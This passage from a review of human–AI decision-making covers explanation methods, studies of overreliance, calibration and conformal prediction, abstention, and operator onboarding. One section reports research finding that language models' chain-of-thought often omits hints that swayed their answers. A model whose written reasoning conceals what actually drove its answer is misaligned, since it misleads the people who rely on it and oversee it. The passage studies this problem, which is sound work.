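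Later work disputes how much failing the test means. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result depends on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed a modified test when each image contained more than one object and only one determined the label. Researchers still use the original test, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new explanation method for images. Passing shows that a map depends on the model's weights, as it must to explain the model, but that dependence alone does not make the map useful to an operator.

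### The case for explanations

Ribeiro and colleagues illustrated their case with a doctor whose software diagnoses flu. LIME shows her that sneezing and headache counted towards the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counted against it. Once she sees these reasons, she can use medical knowledge the model lacks to accept or reject the diagnosis. Explanations can also expose faults in the data. In one known case, patients' identification numbers happened to predict the disease. This would be very hard to notice from the predictions alone but obvious if an explanation listed the number as a reason.

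"'Why Should I Trust You?': Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier" describes an experiment in which explanations helped people choose between two models. One model was trained to classify online posts as being about Christianity or atheism. The other was trained on the same posts after many misleading cues, such as words from message headers, had been removed. The first was right on 94.0% of test posts but only 57.3% of religious websites, and the second on 88.6% and 69.0%. People without expertise in machine learning compared explanations from both and usually chose the second model, which did better on the websites despite its lower test score.

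They also deliberately trained a bad model on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Before seeing explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted this model, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing them, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The students had all taken a machine learning course, and seeing the same ten photographs a second time may have contributed to the change. But they were judging the whole model, while an operator has to decide about one output, and a model that relies on snow is still right about most wolves.

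### Three experiments on people's decisions

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used a model simple enough to show in full. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model that computed a weighted sum of either two or eight features. Some saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its predictions, which were the same for everyone. The coefficients were a complete and accurate explanation of the predictions, which heatmaps may not be.

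In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing what the model would predict. They did not follow its good predictions any more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it overpriced the last apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The result held in a second experiment with prices closer to the US average.

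Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. When people made their own estimates before seeing the model, those who saw the coefficients corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth experiment, some participants read a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients almost disappeared. That note is more like a warning about an error region than an explanation of an output.

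Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that earlier studies reporting benefits from explanations had nearly always used models much more accurate than their users, so anything that persuaded people to accept more outputs would improve their results. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which people and models were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered reasoning questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the model's answer with its confidence score, and others also saw an explanation. The explanations were usually words highlighted by LIME for the reviews, and short arguments written by a person for the law questions.

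On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. Together they reached 89% when people saw the model's confidence score, and 88% when they also saw highlights. Explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and law questions, explaining the model's top answer made people more accurate when that answer was right but less accurate when it was wrong. Highlights that a person selected did no better than automatic ones.

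Book reviews were an exception, because explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the model's mistakes on those reviews without help and learned to rely on it less. Explanations therefore do not always increase overreliance, but people in this study tended to accept the model's outputs whether they were right or wrong.

A third experiment produced a clearer benefit. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked people which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI was right 80% of the time, and its explanation was a highlighted path to the exit it suggested. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted path reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares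 but made no clear difference in those of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. Written directions ("left, left, up") contained the same information but did not reduce overreliance in mazes of any size.

People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. When the part of the path beyond the wall turned blue, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, but only 15 people saw this version. The maze is an unusually favourable case for explanations, because the explanation always exposed the error and anyone could recognise it.

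### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain their results by the effort each option requires. Suppose the model is wrong in a share *e* of cases, accepting a wrong output is as bad for the operator as losing *L* minutes, doing the task herself takes *t* minutes, and checking an explanation takes *v* minutes. Accepting every output loses her the equivalent of *eL* minutes per case on average, while doing every task herself takes *t* minutes per case. Checking every case and redoing the faulty ones takes an average of *v* + *et* minutes per case, assuming the check is conclusive and her own work is correct.

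With *e* = 0.2, *L* = 20 and *t* = 5, accepting the answer loses her 4 minutes on average. A one-minute check reduces this to 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 2 minutes, so checking is worthwhile. If the check takes four minutes, as it might with a long list of directions, the total is 5 minutes and accepting is better. If a mistake loses her 40 minutes, accepting loses 8 on average, and even the four-minute check is worthwhile. If the maze is easy enough to solve in half a minute, she is better off solving it herself, with or without an explanation. People in the experiments surely didn't calculate this, but their behavior fits the pattern. On this account, some overreliance is a reasonable response to explanations that take too much work to check.

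Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, use the same idea to reconcile the wider literature. They argue that an explanation helps with an individual decision only as far as it lets a person verify the answer. They tabulated 29 tasks from published experiments. In 21 tasks, the explanations did not allow verification, and the person and model together did not outperform the better of the two working alone. In five, the explanations allowed verification, and the pair outperformed both. In the remaining three, the pair outperformed both with or without explanations. Fok and Weld already knew these results when they judged which explanations allowed verification, so the table shows only that their theory fits earlier findings, which is weaker support than a successful prediction.

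The three experiments do fit the idea that an explanation helps when it gives people a quick way to check the model's output. A coefficient for bathrooms shows how the model reached a price but not what a buyer would pay. Highlighted praise in a beer review doesn't settle whether the whole review is positive, because the criticism may come later. An explanation that draws a path through a wall, however, shows at once that the suggestion has no support. The heatmaps in Jabbour and colleagues' trial fit the idea too. They gave clinicians no quick way to check the diagnosis, and they recovered little of the accuracy that clinicians lost because of biased models.

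The form of an explanation matters less than whether it lets the operator verify the answer. Highlighted text in a beer review doesn't prove that the model judged the review correctly, but a highlighted sentence from a trusted biography is enough to verify where Einstein was born. Some explanations can verify an answer in only one direction. A valid path proves that a maze has an exit, but a path that goes through a wall doesn't prove that the maze has none. No explanation can verify an answer that depends on future events, such as whether a defendant will reoffend.

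Fok and Weld accept that explanations sometimes help operators catch a model using bad reasons, for example when software diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung, but they see two obstacles. A model often makes mistakes for plausible reasons, so nothing in the explanation looks wrong. It can also be right for bad reasons, in which case the operator may reject a correct answer. Even if she doesn't, she has to work out the case from the beginning.

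*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) seems to contradict them. It reanalysed an experiment on detecting deceptive text and found that all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions, although highlighted words cannot prove that a text is deceptive. But in two earlier studies of this task that Bansal and colleagues list, people working alone were right on 51% and 55% of hotel reviews, while the models were right on about 87%. Accepting the model's answers more often would therefore improve people's decisions even if they verified none of them. The same may be true of some of the studies in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that associates explanations with larger gains over people working alone.

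### When a language model writes out its reasons

Language models can produce an explanation in ordinary prose. Many write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before answering, and some products show these steps or a summary of them. This text looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. Researchers call it faithful if it reflects that process.

In a common test, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the professor. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this research, cites a test of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but reported fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Other researchers cut the reasoning short or insert mistakes into it and see whether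 the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the written reasoning probably did little to produce it. Results vary with the model and the task, and one comparison found reasoning models substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the hint test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A model might also mention a hint that had no effect on its answer, so searching the text for the hint can mislead in both directions. Its experiments used small and medium-sized models. Even if its argument is right, omissions can still mislead an operator. Suppose a doctor tells a language model that she suspects a clot in the lung, and it agrees, listing symptoms that fit. If her remark produced the answer but the text does not mention it, she may mistake the answer for independent support.

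For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider an explanation's faithfulness less important than its verifiability. Even if the model diagnosed the clot in some other way, the doctor can check whether the patient has the symptoms the explanation lists. Unfaithful explanations do more damage over time, because a doctor who uses them to learn when the system fails will form a false mental model of it.

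Readers often find a model's explanations persuasive. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured what share of the answers people judged correct were wrong. When people saw the reasoning steps, they judged 64.5% of answers correct, and 41.9% of those were wrong, so they wrongly accepted about 27 of every 100 answers. When they saw a summary of the reasoning, they judged 58.5% correct, and 43.6% of those were wrong. The share was lowest when people saw points both for and against the answer. These shares depend partly on how often the model errs, so they do not carry over to other systems.

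Source passages seem to affect readers differently from explanations. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked a model's answers against a document. Some had only the document, some also saw relevant passages from it, and others also saw an explanation by a language model. Both kinds of help made checking more efficient without reducing accuracy. But compared with people who had only the document, those who saw an explanation relied on the AI more, and those who saw passages relied on it less. The verification view can account for the efficiency but not for the difference in reliance. Perhaps people rely on the AI less when they have to draw the conclusion from a passage themselves than when they read it in an explanation.

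*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), by Warren and colleagues, reports a more favourable result for explanations. In its fact-checking experiment, explanations did not increase overreliance compared with no explanation, and participants often used the accompanying evidence to recognise explanations that were persuasive but misleading. People who said they relied more on the AI made more use of the explanations, while those who said they relied less made more use of the evidence.

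Showing people the evidence for a model's answer helps only if they use it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links each claim in an answer about scientific papers to the supporting evidence. Participants trusted the model less than with an ordinary interface, but there was no significant change in how much they relied on it. The study had only 26 participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect, and several were short of time and edited little. Expertise may not be enough either. *VArify* (2026) cites a study in which even specialists in knowledge graphs, which store facts as networks, trusted wrong answers too much when helpful-looking diagrams accompanied them.

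*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes a measure of whether a justification helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. This is different from measuring whether people can predict what the model will do. Participants in the apartment experiments could predict that, but they did not correct the model's worst mistake. The paper finds that improving justifications on this measure requires outside information suited to the field. A scan report or the relevant page of a clinical guideline would probably help the doctor who suspects a clot more than another paragraph of the model's reasoning, if she has time to read it.

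## How should an interface show uncertainty, and when should the model decline to answer?

Operators often lack the time to check an output against a guideline, so many interfaces show a number for the model's confidence. Puscas discusses weapon interfaces that would display, for example, an 87% probability that an object is a legitimate target. She asks whether 87% is enough to engage the target, what the remaining 13% means, and whether the display should present 87% certainty or 13% uncertainty. Matthew Johnson, the interviewee who spoke of autonomy "by neglect", described this kind of display as an "AI that mimics a relationship with the human via numbers". However, Puscas also cites studies in which people performed better when they had information about a system's uncertainty.

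### What "87%" means

The number means what it seems to mean only if the model is calibrated. Calibration requires that, for every value *p*,

P(the output is right | the displayed confidence is *p*) = *p*.

The model should be right in 87% of the cases where the display shows 87%, but training does not ensure this. Developers could check this by testing the wrist software on, say, 1,000 new images and grouping the results by confidence.

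| Average confidence shown | Images | Right outputs | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 110 | 55% |
| 75% | 200 | 130 | 65% |
| 87% | 300 | 225 | 75% |
| 98% | 300 | 285 | 95% |

A nurse who sees 87% on this display should read it as 75%. A common summary of such gaps is the expected calibration error, the sum over all groups of (*n*/*N*) × |confidence − share right|, where *n* is the number of images in the group and *N* the total. Here it is 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 12 + 0.3 × 3 = 7.5 percentage points. Developers can often repair the gaps after training by fitting a curve that maps displayed confidence to observed accuracy and showing the corrected number.

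If the weapon's display were calibrated, the 13% would mean that about 13 in every 100 objects with this reading are not legitimate targets. The operator could not tell from the number whether those 13 are decoys or ambulances. The number is also an average over everything that gets the same reading. On the wrist software, a calibrated 87% could combine adults, for whom the output is right 95% of the time, with a smaller number of children, for whom it is right half the time.

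Whether 87% is enough to act on depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose a hospital considers sending a patient home with a broken wrist to be as bad as 20 unnecessary second readings by a radiologist. Sending a patient home with a 13% chance of a fracture is then as bad as 0.13 × 20 = 2.6 unnecessary readings, so the nurse should ask for a second reading. She should do so whenever the chance of a fracture is above one in 20, so she can send the patient home without one if the model gives "no fracture" at 96%, but not at 87%. The hospital can calculate this threshold once and write it into a procedure. For a weapon, the decision to act also depends on who is near the object and what the law requires, which the percentage doesn't take into account.

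There is only indirect evidence on whether an interface should state how certain or how uncertain a model is. Vicente and Matute compared the wordings "20% wrong" and "80% correct", but their results were inconclusive and concerned overall accuracy rather than a single case.

### What people do with a calibrated number

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested a confidence display whose numbers matched the model's accuracy. They asked 72 people to predict from eight attributes, such as age and occupation, whether a person in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000. Participants made their own prediction and then chose between it and the model's. Half were also told that the model was "correct N times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one".

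Without this message, people chose the model's prediction about equally often regardless of its confidence. With it, they chose the model much more often when its confidence was above 80%. This was true even of participants who had to decide whether to hand over the case before seeing the model's prediction. In a small follow-up, nine people saw a chart of each attribute's contribution instead, and their choices did not vary with the model's confidence.

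So people used the number sensibly, but their final predictions were no more accurate. Participants working alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the model was ahead at every level of confidence. When a low number led people to doubt the model's prediction, they had nothing better to replace it with. When the number was high, they had usually agreed with the model already. Zhang and colleagues also gave some participants a fact that the model lacked, the person's marital status, but this made no significant difference. With nine people in each version of the experiment, the study could have missed a small improvement. Still, the explanation is convincing, and it suggests that showing low confidence helps mainly operators who have another way to judge the case, as the nurse does when she examines the wrist.

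Zhang and colleagues wrote "N times out of 10" because earlier research had found that people understand frequencies better than probabilities, but they did not compare the two formats themselves. Their phrase about similar individuals also makes clear that the number describes a group of cases.

### Telling right outputs from wrong ones

A calibrated confidence score can still be useless for deciding about a single case. If a model is right on 75% of images and displays 75% for every image, its calibration error is zero, but the nurse cannot tell which outputs to doubt. She needs right outputs to have higher confidence than wrong ones. Researchers measure this with AUC, which Zech and colleagues used for pneumonia. Here, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. In the table of 1,000 wrist images, it is about 0.72,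 counting ties as half. Correcting the displayed percentages does not improve the AUC, because the correction keeps the cases in the same order.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) call this property metacognitive sensitivity and vary it separately from accuracy. Their 110 participants watched coloured dots move down a screen for three seconds and judged which of four colours was the most common. They then saw an AI's answer with its confidence and could change their own answer. Each participant worked with one of five AIs.

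| AI's accuracy | AUC of its confidence | People's accuracy before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

The AI in the last row was wrong on 45% of trials, yet it helped people more than three AIs that were right on two cases in three, because its confidence almost perfectly separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Someone who accepted the right answers and used her own judgement on the rest would be right on about 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.57 = 81% of trials, assuming she was as accurate on those trials as on the others. Participants came close to that. A hospital that compares products by accuracy alone could therefore buy the less helpful one.

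Real models rarely have such informative confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published AUCs for language models and finds that most lie between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In Li and Steyvers' experiment, people whose AI had confidence with an AUC of 0.76 finished only two points ahead of people whose AI had uninformative confidence. Participants also saw the correct answer after each of 100 trials, so they could learn how informative the AI's confidence was, a chance few nurses get.

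### Why a model can be confident about something unfamiliar

Most classifiers compute a raw score for each label and convert the scores into confidence with a formula called softmax. The confidence in label *k* is exp(*z*ₖ) divided by the sum of exp(*z*) over all labels, where *z* is a label's raw score. With two labels, only the difference between the scores matters. If "no fracture" leads by 1.9, its confidence is 1/(1 + e^−1.9), or 87%. In a model that adds up weighted brightness values, doubling every value in the image doubles the lead to 3.8 and raises the confidence to 98%, although the brighter image contains no new information about the bone.

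The percentages must also add up to 100% across the developers' labels, so even a photograph of a cat gets a percentage for "fracture" and one for "no fracture". Softmax confidence depends on how much higher one label scores than the others, and an image unlike anything in the training data can still produce a large difference. A break along a child's growth plate may contain none of the patterns that raised the score for "fracture" in adults. The model then outputs "no fracture" with high confidence, and the nurse has less reason to doubt it than if the display had shown no number.

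An interface therefore needs a separate warning for inputs outside the operating conditions. The simplest kind applies a written rule to facts already on record. For example, the software displays a warning or withholds its output if the patient is under 16 or the X-ray shows a view the developers never tested. Such rules work only for limits that somebody already knows about.

Developers can also build a statistical check that measures how far each new image is from the training images, usually by comparing values from the model's inner layers, and warns the operator when the distance is unusually large. Suppose they measure this distance for 99 ordinary images kept out of training and show the warning only when a new image is farther away than all 99. If the new image is also ordinary, each of the 100 is equally likely to be the farthest, so the false alarm rate is about 1%. This calculation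 does not show how many unfamiliar images the check will catch. The check may miss a child's wrist because its inner values are close to those of a small adult's, and a harmless change of scanner may set off the warning repeatedly. A warning that gives the reason, such as "not tested on patients under 16", is easier to act on than "unusual input".

### Showing several possible answers

Instead of one label with a percentage, an interface can show every label that remains plausible. Conformal prediction is a way of choosing these labels so that the list includes the right one at a rate set in advance. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, describe the procedure:

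1. Set aside *n* cases with known answers, called the calibration set.
2. Give each case a score, in the simplest version one minus the model's confidence in the right label. A high score means that the model gave the right answer little confidence.
3. Choose an error allowance α, multiply (*n* + 1) by (1 − α), and round up. Sort the scores from smallest to largest, and take the score at that position as the threshold.
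4. For a new case, score every possible label in the same way, and return all labels whose scores do not exceed the threshold.

With 99 calibration cases and an error allowance of 10%, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its right label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of taking one of the first 90 places, in which case the right label is on the list.

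Suppose the threshold is 0.80, so the list includes every label with at least 20% confidence, and the wrist software has three possible labels, "no fracture" and a fracture of either of two bones. If its confidences are 87%, 8% and 5%, in that order, the nurse sees only "no fracture". If they are 48%, 37% and 15%, she sees "no fracture" and one of the two fractures, and the longer list signals more doubt.

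The procedure works with any model, even a badly calibrated one, but the guarantee is an average over cases like those in the calibration set. If a fifth of the patients are children, the lists could include the right label for 96% of adults and only 66% of children and still reach 90% overall. The guarantee no longer holds under distribution shift, for instance when the hospital starts using a different scanner. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so with one particular set of 99 cases, the true rate could easily be 86% or 94%.

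Cresswell and colleagues tested these lists in a randomised trial with 450 people and three tasks: naming objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, choosing the emotion in an online comment, and classifying names in sentences from Wikipedia. Some participants had no help, some saw the model's top three labels, and others saw a conformal list. Both kinds of list included the right answer about equally often, and participants knew this rate. On all three tasks, people with conformal lists were more accurate than people with top-three lists. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal lists and 55.4% with top-three lists.

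Conformal lists are shorter on average than the fixed ones, and their length indicates how confident the model is. On the emotion task they averaged 2.49 labels. When Cresswell and colleagues gave another 50 people conformal lists averaging 2.77 labels, accuracy was only 56.9%. People did best with single-label lists, which were less common in the longer version. The benefit may therefore come largely from shortening the list when the model is confident, and less from warning people when it is not.

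People with lists outperformed the model on the photographs, but on the comments and the names they would have done better by always accepting the model's top answer, which was right on 67.2% of the comments. For objects that the model recognised poorly, such as bandages and batteries, the lists tended to lower people's accuracy below that of people with no help.

No group in the trial saw a single answer with a percentage, so the results do not show which of the two displays is better. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that theory does not answer the question either, because it does not specify how a person should best use a list. In the example above, confidences of 79% and 21% would produce the same two-label list as confidences of 50% and 50%, but the nurse might reasonably act differently in each case. To distinguish them, she would also need the percentages,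 which may be badly calibrated.

### When should the model decline?

If "fracture" and "no fracture" are the only labels, a list that contains both is no more useful to the nurse than no answer, because she still has to decide for herself. A model that abstains passes such a case to a person, usually because its confidence is below a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the error rate among the remaining answers but also lowers coverage, the share of cases the model answers. The 1,000 wrist images illustrate this trade-off.

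| Lowest confidence at which the model answers | Cases answered | Errors among answers | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1,000 | 25% | 0 |
| 75% | 800 | 20% | 110 |
| 87% | 600 | 15% | 240 |
| 98% | 300 | 5% | 465 |

To reduce errors from 25% to 5%, the software has to withhold 465 of its 750 right answers. A loss this large is typical. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* gives the example of a language model that has to discard more than half of its valid answers to make the same reduction. The loss is large because the AUC is limited, meaning that right and wrong answers overlap too much in confidence for any threshold to separate them. According to the same paper, most leading language models seldom decline to answer, and as a result they make false statements at a high rate.

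A lower error rate among the model's answers may not help patients, because someone still has to decide the other cases. With the threshold at 98%, the nurse has to judge 700 images herself. If she is right on 80% of them, she and the model together are right on 285 + 560 = 845 of the 1,000, compared with 750 for the model alone. If she is right on only 60%, the total falls to 705. Zhang and colleagues found that the cases that were hard for their model were also hard for people, so the second outcome is a real possibility.

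The model should therefore decline where the person is likely to do better, after allowing for the person's time. Calibration matters most for this decision. Suppose the nurse is right on 70% of images in every group. She should take over the two groups in which the model is right on 55% and 65%, and together they get 280 + 225 + 285 = 790 right. If the hospital believes the displayed confidence, it will leave the second group to the model, because the displayed 75% is higher than the nurse's 70%, and the total falls to 780.

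### Putting uncertainty into words

Language models usually display no confidence score, so users have to judge an answer from its text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' internal confidence with people's confidence in the models' answers. Across the two main experiments, 301 participants read answers with explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced.

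The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. For people who read the ordinary explanations, the AUC was 0.59 to 0.60, not far above guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy. Some of this overestimate may be due to the choice of questions, which deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence. That choice is less likely to explain the gap in AUC. The models' internal probabilities contained useful information about likely errors, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

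Steyvers and colleagues then had the models begin their answers with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". These phrases strongly affected people's confidence, which was lowest after "I am not sure" and highest after "I am sure". Longer explanations also made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong. To estimate the effect of matching the phrase to the model's internal confidence, the researchers kept only the ratings for answers where the two matched. In that subset, people's confidence was better calibrated and they were better at telling right answers from wrong.

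Matching the words to the model's confidence did not, however, improve people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions. People rarely knew enough to correct the model. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found a similar result with frequencies. Words are also less precise than percentages. Someone has to decide where "somewhat sure" ends and "sure" begins, just as the designer of a red, amber and green light has to decide where each color begins.

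A long answer may be reliable in one sentence and wrong in the next, so designers must decide whether to show uncertainty for the whole answer or for its parts. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared marking uncertainty on individual words or word fragments, on the relations stated in the answer, and on the answer as a whole. Marking words made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at detecting its errors. A single signal for the whole answer made people less confident in their own final decisions. Marking relations did too, and it also led people to click on fewer links and do fewer web searches. They seem to have treated the display as a substitute for checking, which is risky if the model's confidence is no better than usual at separating right from wrong.

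### Learning from a cautious model

All these displays are meant to describe the model accurately, but the most accurate description may not be the best one to learn from. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) describes an experiment in which 300 novices estimated the probability that pictured white blood cells were blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 cells, seeing the right answer after each, and then another 100 with the output of a model that was about 94% accurate. Finally, they judged cells without answers or AI.

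One group saw the model's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate model. A second group saw corrected probabilities, most of them near 0% or 100%, and a third saw only the labels. After the AI was removed, the first group's own probabilities were better calibrated than before. Their calibration error, measured as an average squared gap, fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other groups' error hardly changed. Accuracy rose by three or four points in all three groups, with no clear difference between them.

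Participants had started out far too certain, and the cautious display apparently drew all their estimates towards the middle, with no sign that they had learned which cells were difficult. They were also tested right after the practice, so the improvement may not last. The result could even mislead people designing displays for daily work. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* cites research by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people using an AI made more accurate decisions when its displayed confidence was exaggerated. A toned-down number might suit a trainee who will later work alone, but a nurse deciding about a patient needs the calibrated one. The paper recommends keeping the calibrated probability available and disclosing any number that has been altered for teaching.

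## How can training teach operators where a model fails?

The novices who judged blood cells with a cautious model became less overconfident, but they showed no sign of having learned which cells were difficult. Onboarding, the training operators receive before first using a system, is meant to teach them where the model is and isn't reliable.

Operators ask where a model fails. In *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a model's predictions for prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for a particular output, the pathologists wanted to know the model's known strengths and limitations, the goal its developers had optimised it for, and its point of view. Pathologists differ in how severely they grade the same tumour, and a model learns the habits of those who labelled its training data. The pathologists compared this information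 to what they know about a colleague before asking for a second opinion.

Developers can also learn from preparing training materials. In *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, Cai, Winter and colleagues report that writing them for an assistant that grades prostate cancer changed the development team's understanding of what its users needed.

Interviews show what operators want, but not whether getting it improves their decisions. Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024) interviewed 12 health professionals and four students for *Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI*. They note that researchers still know little about how to introduce AI systems to people without a technical background. Most of the experiments below used simple tasks and participants recruited online.

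### Which error regions can people learn?

In *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) asked people to decide whether objects on an imaginary assembly line were defective. For each object, they could accept the recommendation of an AI called Marvin or press a button that computed the right answer. Accepting a right recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so people couldn't judge the objects by eye and could earn much only by learning when Marvin failed.

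If Marvin is wrong with probability *p*, a worker who accepts earns 4(1 − *p*) − 16*p* = 4 − 20*p* cents on average, so a worker should accept only when *p* is below 20%.

For one worker, Marvin failed on every small circle. After losing money on a small red circle, she learned to override Marvin on small red circles but kept accepting its advice about small blue ones. She learned about the blue ones separately, made another mistake on a red one, and treated all small circles alike only after about 45 rounds. Her early mental model was too narrow, but people can also form one that is too broad, for example by distrusting Marvin on every small object.

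Workers earned more when one combination of features, such as red and square, defined the error region than when two did, such as "red and square, or small and circular". Two combinations also cover more objects, which leaves fewer chances to earn 4 cents, so part of the difference may not reflect learning. Earnings generally fell as the number of visible features rose, probably because workers had more possible rules to consider.

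Workers also learned better when Marvin's errors were more consistent. When Marvin failed on 85% or 70% of the objects in the error region and never outside it, workers improved with practice, although the less consistent errors made them slower to trust Marvin where it was right. When it failed on 85% of objects inside the region and 15% outside, the share of workers taking the best action stayed close to half. By the formula above, accepting outside the region then earned only 4 − 20 × 0.15 = 1 cent on average, so workers had little reason to learn when they could accept. But most real models make some scattered errors like these. The researchers also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to exclude people who weren't trying, which may make learning look faster than it is.

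Training can teach an operator about an error region only if someone can describe the region and she can recognise the cases that fall in it. Errors that follow a strict rule can still look random to her if the rule depends on something she cannot see. Suppose the wrist software fails on images that one scanner compresses in an unusual way, and nothing on the screen names the scanner. The nurse cannot learn this pattern from experience, and telling her about it would not help until the designers display the scanner's name.

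Bansal, Nushi and colleagues conclude that buyers and developers should sometimes accept a slightly less accurate model with a simpler error region. The wrist model was right on 85 of 100 patients, but ten of its 15 mistakes were on children, and a nurse who knew this could get 91 right. A rival product might be right on 88 patients, with its mistakes scattered. Unless the nurse had her own evidence about individual cases, she could do no better than accept every output and get 88 right. This advice rests on few experiments. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a conference paper on the same subject, notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of error.

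### Choosing examples that people will generalise from

Marvin's users learned where it made errors by losing money. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) proposes having operators work through a few selected cases before they use the model. Operators will apply what they learn from each case to others that seem similar, so choosing the cases well requires predicting how far operators will generalise.

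Their simulated learner starts with a habit, such as accepting everything. Each teaching example gives her an action, either "use the model" or "decide yourself", and a radius, which sets how similar a new case must be for the lesson to apply. Faced with a new case, she recalls the examples whose radius reaches it and follows the majority of their actions, giving more weight to closer examples. If no example reaches the case, she falls back on her habit. The procedure for choosing examples works as follows:

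1. Collect cases with known answers, along with the model's outputs and an estimate of how often people get each case right.
2. For every available case and every possible radius, calculate how many mistakes the simulated learner would make after learning that example.
3. Add the example and radius that reduce her mistakes most.
4. Repeat until the lesson has the desired number of examples.

The 100 wrist patients show why the radius matters. A nurse who accepts every model answer makes 15 mistakes. Suppose she learns from one child's X-ray to decide for herself. If she does this for all 20 children, she makes four mistakes on them instead of the model's ten, and the total falls to nine. If she does it for only half the children, the total is about 12. If she does it for all the children and 20 small-boned adults, on whom the model makes one mistake and she makes four, the total is again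 12. The procedure would pick the radius that covers just the children.

Mozannar and colleagues proved that adding the best example at each step achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the largest reduction in mistakes possible with the same number of examples, though it does not always produce the best set. The proof assumes that the learner behaves like the simulated one and never applies a lesson to cases that call for the opposite action.

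The procedure also needs data on the mistakes people make when working unaided. In one simulation with 30 examples, the learner scored 6.4 percentage points below the best achievable accuracy when the procedure had full information, and 13.5 points below when it had no data on her unaided mistakes. Without any teaching, she scored 16.7 points below. A hospital that wants to use the method therefore has to record nurses' unaided judgements as well as the model's test results.

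For each chosen example, the learner first answers alone and then sees the right answer, the model's answer and the recommended action. Next she sees two cases near the edge of the region that call for opposite actions, and finally she writes a rule in her own words.

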